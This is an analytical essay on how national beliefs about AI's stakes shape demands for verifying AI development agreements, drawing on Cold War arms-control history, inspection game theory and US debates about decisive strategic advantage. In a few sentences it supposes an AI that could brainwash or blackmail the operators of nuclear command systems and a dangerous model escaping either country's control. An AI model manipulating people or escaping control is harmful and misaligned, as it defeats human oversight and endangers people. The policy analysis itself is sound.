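# How differing national beliefs about AI's stakes shape demands for verification

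## What verifying an AI agreement means, and when it is good enough

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. In nuclear arms control, it involves satellites, inspectors, data exchanges and analysts who interpret the results. Researchers have begun to develop equivalents for artificial intelligence (AI), in case governments decide to limit how companies and states develop it. As of October 2026, no agreement limiting AI development is in force, though the United States and China have begun to talk about the technology. No government appears to have said publicly how much hidden cheating it would tolerate.

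Better inspection equipment would settle only part of the disagreement over whether verification is good enough. Suppose two states consider the same limit and the same inspectors, and agree that the scheme would miss one serious violation in five. One state may accept that while the other refuses to sign, because they disagree about how much a missed violation would harm them.

Something similar happened within the United States over New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior US military officer, as crediting the treaty with "a much more effective, transparent verification method" than its 1991 predecessor, START. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) judged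 the same scheme far less effective than the old one. Smith, who had analysed the treaty as a Senate intelligence committee staff member, objected that ten warhead inspections a year covered only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. He worried even more that the treaty allowed Russia to keep spare warheads, which it could load onto its missiles quickly in a crisis. Yet he accepted that Russia appeared to be complying. Much of his disagreement with the treaty's supporters was about how much its gaps could hurt the United States.

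### What an agreement could limit

Most proposals start from computing power, because training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are relatively easy to count. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and an agreement could cap the number of operations used to train any one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a level above which training would be forbidden. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest. The strictest comes from a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields. That draft would also require monitoring for groups of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s, an Nvidia chip the field uses as a standard unit of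 computing power.

States could instead limit the chips themselves by capping production, registering every chip's location or gathering all chips into monitored buildings. They could also limit deployment, the release of a model for wide use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must first test how far a model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. Or an agreement could limit capabilities by forbidding models that can do certain dangerous things, however little compute went into them. That comes closest to what governments fear, but capabilities are hard to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of testing models as still in its early stages, which is one reason it uses training compute as a proxy.

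Whichever limit states chose, inspectors would look at much the same things. They would count chips, visit data centres and install tamper-proof cameras. Sensors would measure the power a data centre draws and the traffic between its chips. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run to check the result against the records. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues divide this work into two jobs. The first is to confirm that declared computing is what its owner claims. The second is to establish that there is no large-scale undeclared computing, which requires finding buildings that nobody has disclosed.

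Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart expected the great majority of the approaches they reviewed to need years of research first, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. That substitution makes verification more intrusive because inspectors need more access to sites, chips, staff and secrets.

### Why some cheating can always get through

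No treaty is "100% verifiable", as Woolf puts it, partly because inspectors can find evidence that proves a violation, but no amount of evidence can prove that there has been none. Allan Krass made this point in 1985 in *The politics of verification*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

For AI, the size of the gap can be roughly estimated. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because such sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. At a tenth of that size, the coolers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. If a state were hiding chips, the two researchers could not rule out a hidden cluster (an undeclared set of AI chips used to break a limit)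 of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million of 20.2 million chips cannot be traced to an owner. These figures are uncertain. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

How much such a cluster matters depends first on the agreement's compute limit. Failing to detect it would defeat an agreement with a low cap but do little harm to one with a high cap. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them would then pass a cap of 10²⁴ operations in three days and a cap of 10²⁵ in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A hundred thousand would get there in nine or ten months.

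Every agreement involves a judgement, written down or not, about how large and how likely a hidden violation can be before a state would prefer to have no agreement. The comparison with having no agreement is easy to forget. When a senator asked Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, whether his wife would settle for his being "adequately" faithful, Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative, SIPRI recounts.

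### Two beliefs about what AI is worth

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that one state can impose its will on its rivals and they cannot undo it. A state that could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear missiles in one strike would have such an advantage. Many people in US national security expect very advanced AI to provide something comparable, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks.

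Chinese official documents mostly present AI as a general-purpose technology, one whose value comes from spreading slowly through many industries. Electricity is the standard example. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw most of the productivity gain in the 1920s, once they had rebuilt their floors around small electric motors.

The more a state thinks a hidden violation would be worth, the higher the chance of detection it will want before it signs. If AI confers a decisive advantage, a state that fails to detect one hidden computing cluster could lose everything the agreement was meant to protect. If AI is more like electricity, the same cluster would give the violator a better model, which its firms would then need years to put to use.

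### Nitze's test

American officials spent two decades trying to define when verification was good enough. During the arms talks of the 1970s, Woolf explains, the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. Officials under President Reagan thought this too lax, because they believed the Soviet Union broke treaty provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States suffered politically if it seemed to tolerate this. They replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification, which was meant to catch these lesser violations as well. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, an advocacy paper of the time, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant too.

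Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave the best-known statement of the new standard at 1988 Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes his definition, which says that if the other side went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". A scheme can fail this test because inspectors never see the violation or because they see it too late for any response to matter.

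Nitze defined "effective" verification in nearly the same terms as the old definition of "adequate". Woolf finds the two standards quite similar in practice, and SIPRI had already dismissed the change of word as little more than semantic and symbolic. The real difference was in how the standards treated small violations. James Baker, the secretary of state, restored that difference in 1992, when he told the Senate that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

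The Central Intelligence Agency's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* shows how the test works. In it, the agency's deputy director said the Soviet Union could hide a banned missile somewhere on its territory. He said only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, offered hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being seen. A few hidden missiles did not add up to a significant force, so the verification scheme passed the test.

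Verification of the INF Treaty did miss some missiles. In 1990 the United States learned that 72 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type the treaty abolished, were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. It accused the Soviet Union of having negotiated in bad faith. But the US government concluded in a 1993 report that the treaty had on balance strengthened western security. Hafemeister notes that the Soviet Union had by then destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty.

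### The nuclear inspectors' numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a more exact version of the same idea. Its inspectors aim to detect in good time any diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The time limits depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is to detect diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

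Inspectors can plan their visits around numbers like these, but not around Nitze's sentence. Still, one bomb is the right unit only if one bomb would make a difference, as it plausibly would for a state that has none. SIPRI describes a proposal to halt the production of bomb material under which verification would count as adequate if it could reveal hidden production above 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That standard would have let about a tonne of plutonium a year go unnoticed, or 125 of the IAEA's significant quantities. This was arguably tolerable militarily for a superpower with tens of thousands of warheads. Harold Brown saw the difficulty as political, because an accusation that a president had judged verification adequate when it could miss so many secret bombs a year would probably make the front page of the *New York Times*.

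The negotiators of the treaty banning nuclear tests accepted a one-kiloton explosion as the baseline for designing an affordable monitoring network, according to *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009). The paper treats military significance as fundamental to any standard of verification.

### What counts as significant

All these tests depend on the word "significant", or on a number used in its place, and inspectors cannot decide what it means. In the Cold War, its meaning came largely from beliefs about what nuclear weapons were good for. SIPRI observes that Americans who thought the weapons served only to deter a nuclear attack could tolerate substantial shifts in the balance and tended to accept looser verification. Those who thought a margin of superiority could be used to coerce a rival tended to want every violation caught. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was an extreme case,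 with no detailed verification measures at all, and a Russian violation would have done the United States almost no harm. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty and that the United States planned to cut its weapons whatever Russia did.

Beliefs about stakes are only one influence on how much verification states demand. Rumsfeld was also relying on better relations with Russia, and SIPRI stresses that states ask for stricter verification the more hostile they are to each other. Some demands are insincere, because officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons find it convenient to call it unverifiable. A call for strict inspection alone is therefore weak evidence of what a government believes about the technology.

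For AI, "significant" has no agreed meaning yet, and a lasting one may be hard to find. Physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as methods improve. A "significant quantity" of chips would therefore shrink over time, towards the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot find.

The time limit for detecting a violation is just as unsettled. The hidden cluster would pass a cap of 10²⁵ operations in a month. A state that expects a decisive advantage would have to learn of this within that month, or soon after, for the warning to be useful. A state that expects slow diffusion could learn of it a year later and still respond by training a similar model. Each belief would imply a different deadline, but neither Washington nor Beijing has set one.

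## How a belief about stakes becomes a required chance of detection

The example below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units, to show how much a belief about AI's value can change the standard a state sets for inspectors. It has to cover both whether a state that fears cheating should sign anyway and whether its rival should cheat.

### Whether to sign

Take a state that is considering an agreement to limit AI development. The agreement is worth B to it, compared with having none. There is a chance π that the rival cheats, and inspectors find the cheating before it pays off with probability p, the detection probability. If they miss it, the state suffers a loss L, because it held back while its rival went ahead. Baker and colleagues describe the same worry when they write that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage. The chance of an undetected violation is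 π(1 − p), so on average the state does at least as well by signing if

B ≥ π(1 − p)L, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − B/(πL).

Suppose the agreement is worth 10 and the chance of cheating is 0.2.

| Loss from undetected cheating (L) | Required detection probability (p) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 20 | none |

If the loss is 20, the state would lose 4 on average even if inspectors never found anything. That is less than the agreement is worth, so the state could sign without verification. The same is true for any loss up to 50.

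A state's beliefs about AI affect the calculation through L. A state that expects AI to give a decisive advantage would put itself in the top row, and one that thinks of AI as something like electricity would be much nearer the bottom. Under the scheme that misses one serious violation in five, the state with a loss of 100 expects to lose 4 and signs, while the state with a loss of 1,000 expects to lose 40 and refuses.

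The share of violations a state can tolerate missing is B/(πL), so each tenfold rise in L cuts it to a tenth. It is 50 percent when L is 100, 5 percent when L is 1,000 and 0.5 percent when L is 10,000. No inspection scheme for AI is likely to achieve a miss rate of 0.5 percent soon, because much of the equipment does not exist yet.

But the required detection probability depends as much on B and π as on L. If the chance of cheating fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the state with a loss of 1,000 would need a detection probability of only 0.5. The same would be true if, instead, the agreement were worth 100 to it rather than 10. A government that thinks advanced AI is enormously powerful may well place a high value on an agreement restraining it, which would partly offset the effect of a high L.

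### Whether to cheat

The chance of cheating is not a fixed property of the rival, which will take the inspectors into account. Suppose it gains G from a violation that nobody finds and pays a penalty C for one that inspectors do find. Cheating brings it (1 − p)G − pC on average, so the inspectors deter it if

p ≥ G/(G + C).

If the penalty is 10, deterring a rival that stands to gain 100 requires a detection probability of 0.91, compared with 0.33 for a rival that stands to gain only 5.

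The belief that matters here is the rival's own. A state might put its loss at 1,000 while its rival sees a gain of only 5. Inspectors who found one violation in three would then be enough to keep the rival honest. The first state cannot observe that gain, though, and would go on asking for 0.95 for as long as it put the chance of cheating at 0.2. (Wrong guesses of this kind have consequences of their own, which a later section takes up.)

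Heavier penalties can make up for weak inspection. If inspectors find half of all violations, the penalty has to equal the gain from cheating, but if they find four in five, a penalty of a quarter of the gain is enough. A scheme with modest sensors could therefore deter even a rival that expected a large gain, provided somebody could impose a heavy enough penalty.

### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought arms control was weakest in its response to detected violations. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. The following January, he asked in *Foreign Affairs*: "After detection—what?" He meant the question literally, though people tended to remember it as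 a rhetorical flourish. Roberts (2001) revisits the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé wrote that a state will cheat, however good the inspectors, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

Iklé considered the possible reactions to a detected violation and found most of them too weak. International condemnation fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions might worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured country might not want to risk its other policies to maintain them. It could also take what Iklé called "restorative measures", rebuilding its forces to where they would have been without the treaty. But a violator that faces nothing worse than this has little to lose. Iklé described the outcome as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the violator wins if nobody notices and both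 sides are back where they started if somebody does.

In the deterrence formula, a purely restorative response means a penalty of zero, so the required detection probability is G/G, or 1, however small the gain. This slightly overstates the requirement, because a cheat that valued the treaty is also penalised when it collapses. Iklé preferred a response that went beyond restoration. The injured country would treat the violation as proof of hostile intent, give up on restraint and arm itself until the violator was worse off than if it had complied. He expected this to deter better, but was pessimistic about finding a country willing to carry a heavier defence burden and risk a faster arms race.

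For AI, deterrence is hardest if the violation is itself decisive, because the victim then cannot punish it. The penalty disappears when the gain is largest, so no detection probability below 1 deters cheating. Deterrence is harder still if the cheat keeps part of its gain after inspectors catch it. If it keeps half, the required probability of detection becomes G/(G/2 + C), where G is the gain and C is the penalty. With a penalty of 10, this is 0.4 for a gain of 5 but 1.67 for a gain of 100, so even certain detection would not deter cheating for the larger gain.

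That argument assumes the response comes too late. An unfinished training run in a hidden cluster gives the cheat no decisive advantage yet, and a rival that expects ruin has strong reasons to react hard while it still can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the dangers of AGI, by which they mean AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If states believe that AGI brings a decisive advantage, they have an incentive to attack a rival before it gets there. So the belief that makes a late penalty worthless could lead a rival to impose an enormous one if it caught the violation early. Deterrence would then depend heavily on how soon inspectors found the violation, as it does in Nitze's test. It is unclear, though, whether any government would go to war over a data centre, and a nuclear-armed cheat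 might reasonably bet that its rival would not.

Penalties short of war usually need other countries to join in, so they depend on what those countries believe. Roberts points out that states are slow to enforce a treaty against a violator that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. If most governments thought of AI as a source of gradual growth, they might see a hidden cluster as a kind of unfair trade practice. A victim that believed it faced permanent subordination would then have trouble persuading them to stop trading with the violator.

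### Steady losses and thresholds

In practice, the damage from a violation, L, would depend on how much the rival had hidden, although we have treated it as a single number so far. The two beliefs about AI suggest different ways for the damage to grow as the rival hides more.

Suppose first that the harm to the other side grows by 1 for every thousand hidden chips. Then suppose instead that there is a threshold at 100,000 chips, so that a smaller hidden cluster does no harm and any cluster of that size or larger does 1,000 units of harm. With the same agreement as before (B = 10, π = 0.2), the required detection probabilities are as follows.

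| Hidden chips | Steady loss | Required p | Threshold loss | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | none | 0 | none |
| 50,000 | 50 | none | 0 | none |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 200,000 | 200 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

Older work on weapons includes both gains that shrink with each additional weapon and gains that jump at a threshold. In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a report from the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, Lippitz and Strait (1989) assumed that a government deploys its most valuable weapons first, so each additional one adds less. Inspections can then deter cheating without finding anything, because a government that has to scatter its factories to hide them pays more for each illegal missile, and eventually the next one isn't worth the cost. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) gives an example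 of a threshold, in which a state diverts nuclear material a little at a time and gets its largest reward when it has enough for a bomb.

A decisive advantage is also a threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include such a threshold in their definition of a race to AGI, because a race needs a finishing line, which GDP, for example, doesn't have. They add that losing would be far less frightening if AI gave no decisive advantage, because the losers could eventually catch up. The electricity view better fits the steady case, or perhaps the Livermore curve, on which extra computing brings diminishing returns.

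In the table, the state that believes in a threshold is more relaxed about small violations than the other state, because they do it no harm. The CIA's tolerance of a few hidden Soviet missiles rested on somewhat similar reasoning. But a state can only tolerate small violations on these grounds if it knows where the threshold is. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that 20,000 chips would be enough to cross it, its expected loss from a cluster of that size is 100 and it needs a detection probability of 0.5. If it thinks the chance is one in two, it needs 0.9. Since the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, nobody can be sure of the threshold for long, and a state that fears a threshold it cannot locate will want to catch small clusters as well as large ones.

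A slow violation also gives inspectors more chances to detect it. The earlier estimate was that 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to pass a cap of 10²⁷ operations, while 100,000 would need nine or ten months. Suppose inspectors had a one in ten chance each month of finding either cluster. They would almost certainly find the smaller one before it passed the cap, but would have only a 61 to 65 percent chance of finding the larger one in time. They would need about 29 months to reach a 95 percent chance. These figures are optimistic because they treat each month's chance as independent, and a site hidden well enough to escape notice one month will probably escape it the next for the same reason.

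### What inspection games add

Mathematicians have studied problems like this since the early 1960s, when talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck over inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three (O'Neill 1991, *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*). With so few inspections, it mattered how inspectors used them.

Melvin Dresher, at RAND, modelled this in 1962 as a game over a fixed number of periods. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other player cheats at most once and can count the inspections so far. An inspection in the same period as a violation always catches it, and whatever one player gains the other loses. The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. An inspector who always chose the same period would leave the other one free for cheating, so the choice has to be random. If the penalty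 for being caught is as large as the reward for cheating undetected, the inspector should inspect in the first period one time in three, and the violator then gains a third of the full reward on average.

Dresher found formulas for what the violator can expect in larger games, and von Stengel later extended them to repeated violations with different rewards. With twelve months and three inspections, the violator can expect 55 percent of the reward from a single violation, which falls to 18 percent with six inspections.

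Von Stengel also proved that the best inspection schedule depends on the periods and inspections remaining and on the ratio of the penalty to the reward, but not on the size of the rewards or the number of violations the other side intends. The size of the gain also drops out of the deterrence formula if the penalty is b times the gain, because G/(G + C) becomes 1/(1 + b). Higher stakes would then require no extra inspection, so long as penalties grew in proportion.

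He gets this result by assuming that the penalty in his game is always the same multiple of the reward. That is a natural assumption for fare dodging or tax evasion, where a court can scale the fine to the offence. Iklé's argument gives reason to doubt it for the largest prizes in international politics, and most of all for a decisive one. If the ratio of penalty to reward falls as the prize grows, the required detection probability rises towards 1.

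Games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss leave out much of what matters in inspections. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's 1996 book *Compliance Quantified*, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms and that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), *Inspection Games over Time*, the game theorist Akira Okada writes that if the inspector simply presumes the other side will cheat and wants to find out quickly, the best plan depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, which engineers can measure. If the aim is to deter cheating, the model also needs "political parameters", meaning how much each side values each outcome. Engineers cannot supply these values, and Washington and Beijing may differ on them.

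Michael Maschler dropped the assumption of pure conflict in 1966 and let the inspector commit publicly to a random schedule. In von Stengel's version of this game, the other side behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. Without the commitment, an inspector who expects no cheating is tempted to stop inspecting, which makes cheating worthwhile again. O'Neill doubts that governments can commit themselves in this way to making accusations, because they would sometimes have to make one they did not believe, on weak evidence, and wreck a treaty they wanted to keep. A treaty that required a certain number of random visits would be less demanding.

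Later models address deadlines and the decision to sign. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) studies violations that inspectors must find within a "critical time" for the agreement to meet its purpose. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) works out when an agreement is desirable if detection is imperfect and no outside power enforces it. It also finds that the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it. A simple calculation suggests why. If a detection probability of 0.33 is enough to deter the rival, a method that catches half of all violations must be used two-thirds of the time, but one that catches nine in ten is needed only 37 percent of the time. If deterrence requires a probability of 0.91, the method that catches half is not enough even when it runs constantly.

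### False alarms

A detection probability on its own can be misleading. As defense secretary in 1979, Harold Brown described a scale on which a 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence" and 10 to 50 percent as "low". O'Neill objects that an inspector could reach 100 percent by always declaring a violation, regardless of the evidence. The false accusations would then cause the treaty to collapse.

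False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be accused even if it complies has less reason to comply. Lippitz and Strait include this effect in their condition, which reduces to G/(G + C) when there are no false alarms. If the rival with a gain of 5 and a penalty of 10 had a one in ten chance of being falsely accused when it complied, and faced the same penalty, the detection probability needed to deter it would rise from 0.33 to 0.40.

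High stakes are likely to make false alarms more common. O'Neill explains that a government deciding whether to accuse another of cheating has to weigh its evidence against its prior beliefs about the other side and the harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose a false accusation destroys an agreement worth B, while a correct one prevents the whole loss from cheating, L. The government should then accuse once it thinks the probability of cheating is above B/(B + L). If B is 10, that threshold is 33 percent for a loss of 20, 9 percent for a loss of 100, and 1 percent for a loss of 1,000. A government that expected the largest loss, because it believed cheating would bring a decisive advantage, could rationally abandon the agreement over evidence that was 99 percent likely to have an innocent explanation. Its rival, knowing this, would have less to gain from complying.

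Better sensors help, but they do not always make it easier to decide whether to accuse a rival of cheating. In one of O'Neill's examples, an improved sensor catches 76 percent of violations instead of 30 percent and raises half as many false alarms. Cheating falls from 53 percent of cases to 12 percent. But when the new sensor signals a violation, the observer is only 50 percent sure that one occurred, down from 63 percent with the old sensor, because the observer knows the rival would rarely cheat against such a good system. An observer with a loss of 1,000 would still accuse.

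### What the numbers leave out

No government has a ready figure for L. Lippitz and Strait say that nobody can fix the exact detection probabilities that would enforce a real treaty, and that it is probably not appropriate to try, given "multi-faceted governments" and values that keep changing. O'Neill likewise meant his model to clarify the structure of the decision, not to predict numbers. The formulas are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size. Other things equal, a state that fears a larger loss will want a higher chance of detection, and a rival that expects a larger gain will be harder to deter.

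Even the direction depends on assuming that governments decide by expected value. A government might refuse to accept a 2 percent risk of permanent subordination however high the agreement's expected value, much as homeowners pay more for insurance than the damage they expect. Its standard would then be stricter than the formula suggests.

Officials in the same government can also disagree. Suppose a defence ministry puts the loss at 1,000 and a commerce ministry puts it at 20. Weighting the two estimates equally gives a required detection probability of 0.90, much closer to what the defence ministry wants than to what the commerce ministry wants, because the larger loss dominates the average. But governments do not settle arguments by averaging, and who has a veto may matter more. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so a worried minority of just over a third could block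 any treaty that fell short of its own standard.

Stated beliefs may be bargaining positions. In the test-ban talks, the United States asked for seven inspections and the Soviet Union offered three, but how serious either government thought a missed test would be cannot be inferred from those numbers. A state has reason to exaggerate its fears if it wants access to its rival's data centres, and to play down what it could gain by cheating if it wants to keep inspectors out. O'Neill warned that opponents of arms control could use the call for unambiguous evidence as a slogan to block worthwhile agreements. What a government spends on AI, or gives up to slow a rival down, is better evidence of how high it thinks the stakes are than what its negotiators say, although governments spend money on AI for many other reasons.

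## The American case that advanced AI could be decisive

The worked example used a loss of 1,000 for a state that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage. Many Americans who write about national security expect that, and some officials talk as if they do. But they mean different things by winning, and the US government has not always acted as though it feared the largest loss.

### From Bostrom to the AI Action Plan

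The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition is very demanding, requiring technological and other advantages large enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). Bostrom was asking what the first project to build superintelligence could do with it, and that project could belong to a company or a state.

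Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to China. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would depend on the race to AGI. It reportedly found an audience among US policymakers.

The idea reached Congress in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Their first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which they defined as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. They wanted AI and data centre companies to get multiyear contracts and top defence priority for their supplies. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was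 critical for the United States to be the first mover. The recommendation does not specify what the first country to reach AGI could then do to the second.

RAND researchers were more cautious. Mitre (2025) based his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He called AGI plausible and its timing uncertain, and listed a sudden "wonder weapon" as one of five national security problems. The others were a broader shift in the balance of power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race itself.

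*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly", which most of this literature does not. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its rivals in most contests but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly could escape that fear too and would control its rivals' fate. Only the monopoly is decisive in the sense that rivals could not undo it.

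Racing was official policy by July 2025, when the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and called victory imperative for the United States and its allies. That does not amount to claiming that the winner will dominate everyone else, since a country can badly want to win even if losing would only make it poorer. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order that November, is similarly ambiguous. A passage of the order quoted in *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but describes AI as a frontier of "scientific discovery and economic growth" and does not mention AGI.

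### Four routes to a decisive advantage

The general argument is that AGI could do most human work, including research, so whoever controls it would gain an economic and technological lead and then turn it into military power. Writers have also suggested several more specific routes to such power. The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest American case against these routes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

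**Cyber attack.** Mitre asked senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans in the field. Its owner might find so many holes in a rival's networks that it could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the rival unable to retaliate in kind. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an attack that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but they count this as subnuclear dominance because the victim would still have its missiles. To be decisive, the attack would also have to disable the systems leaders use to order a nuclear launch, and succeed on the first attempt.

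Fearon answers that a state can cut those systems off from outside networks. He admits that this would fail against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them, and says he does not know what could be done then. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

AI might design much better drones, or weapons nobody has thought of. But Fearon points out that somebody would still have to build the factories and reorganise the armed forces, which involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Mitre argues from military history that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. The country leading in AI would therefore have to produce and field the new weapons in large numbers before its rival could respond, then use them against a country that could still destroy some of its cities.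 Fearon thinks such a country is dangerous to invade however good the attacker's drones are.

AI could produce a strategic monopoly by undermining nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might reveal a rival's submarines by making the ocean "transparent", or find all the rival's mobile missile launchers. It might also make missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike.

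A disarming strike is difficult because nearly every part of it has to work. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, either on the ground or in flight. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the attacker could miss only about one warhead in 5,800. This calculation assumes that each warhead is stopped or missed independently, but a single undetected submarine carries many. If failures cluster in this way, the attacker is more likely to stop every warhead, but many more get through when it fails.

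No attacker could test such a system at full scale beforehand. Fearon also thinks the rival would respond as the danger grew, with decoys, randomised movements or other means of delivery. He asks why a state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear devices if smugglers can get huge quantities of drugs into a country. Such an advantage would therefore be decisive only if it arrived faster than the rival could adapt, and if the leading state trusted an untested system to protect its cities. It might still be useful for coercion, since a rival unsure whether its deterrent worked could back down in a crisis.

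**Economic weight.** Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so that a country's power would depend on how many advanced chips it has and how good its AI is. Whether this would be decisive depends mainly on how fast it happens. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first becomes ten times larger in 35 years. At 30 percent a year, it takes about ten years. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to grow far faster than any large economy has, over years in which the rival could neither copy the technology nor buy it, and even then the rival would still have nuclear weapons.

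The believers' best reply is that superintelligence would not be limited to one of these routes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a way to speed up all military innovation, warn of superweapons that nobody can yet foresee, and compare a country that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Fearon compares arguments like this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, no threat can be ruled out and no policy can protect against it. He has a point, but it does not show that unforeseen weapons are impossible, and his case is strongest against the routes people have described in detail.

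The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but give no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Winning the race would then require opening a wide gap, not just reaching AGI first. Many people who expect such a gap think AI will speed up AI research, a possibility discussed later.

### How doubt changes the game

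Fearon concludes that neither a decisive wonder weapon nor an AI-driven shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He worries more about terrorists and other small groups using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, or to spread distrust until governments can no longer function. On this view, a hidden Chinese cluster would alarm Washington less than a dangerous model escaping either country's control, which both governments would have a common interest in preventing.

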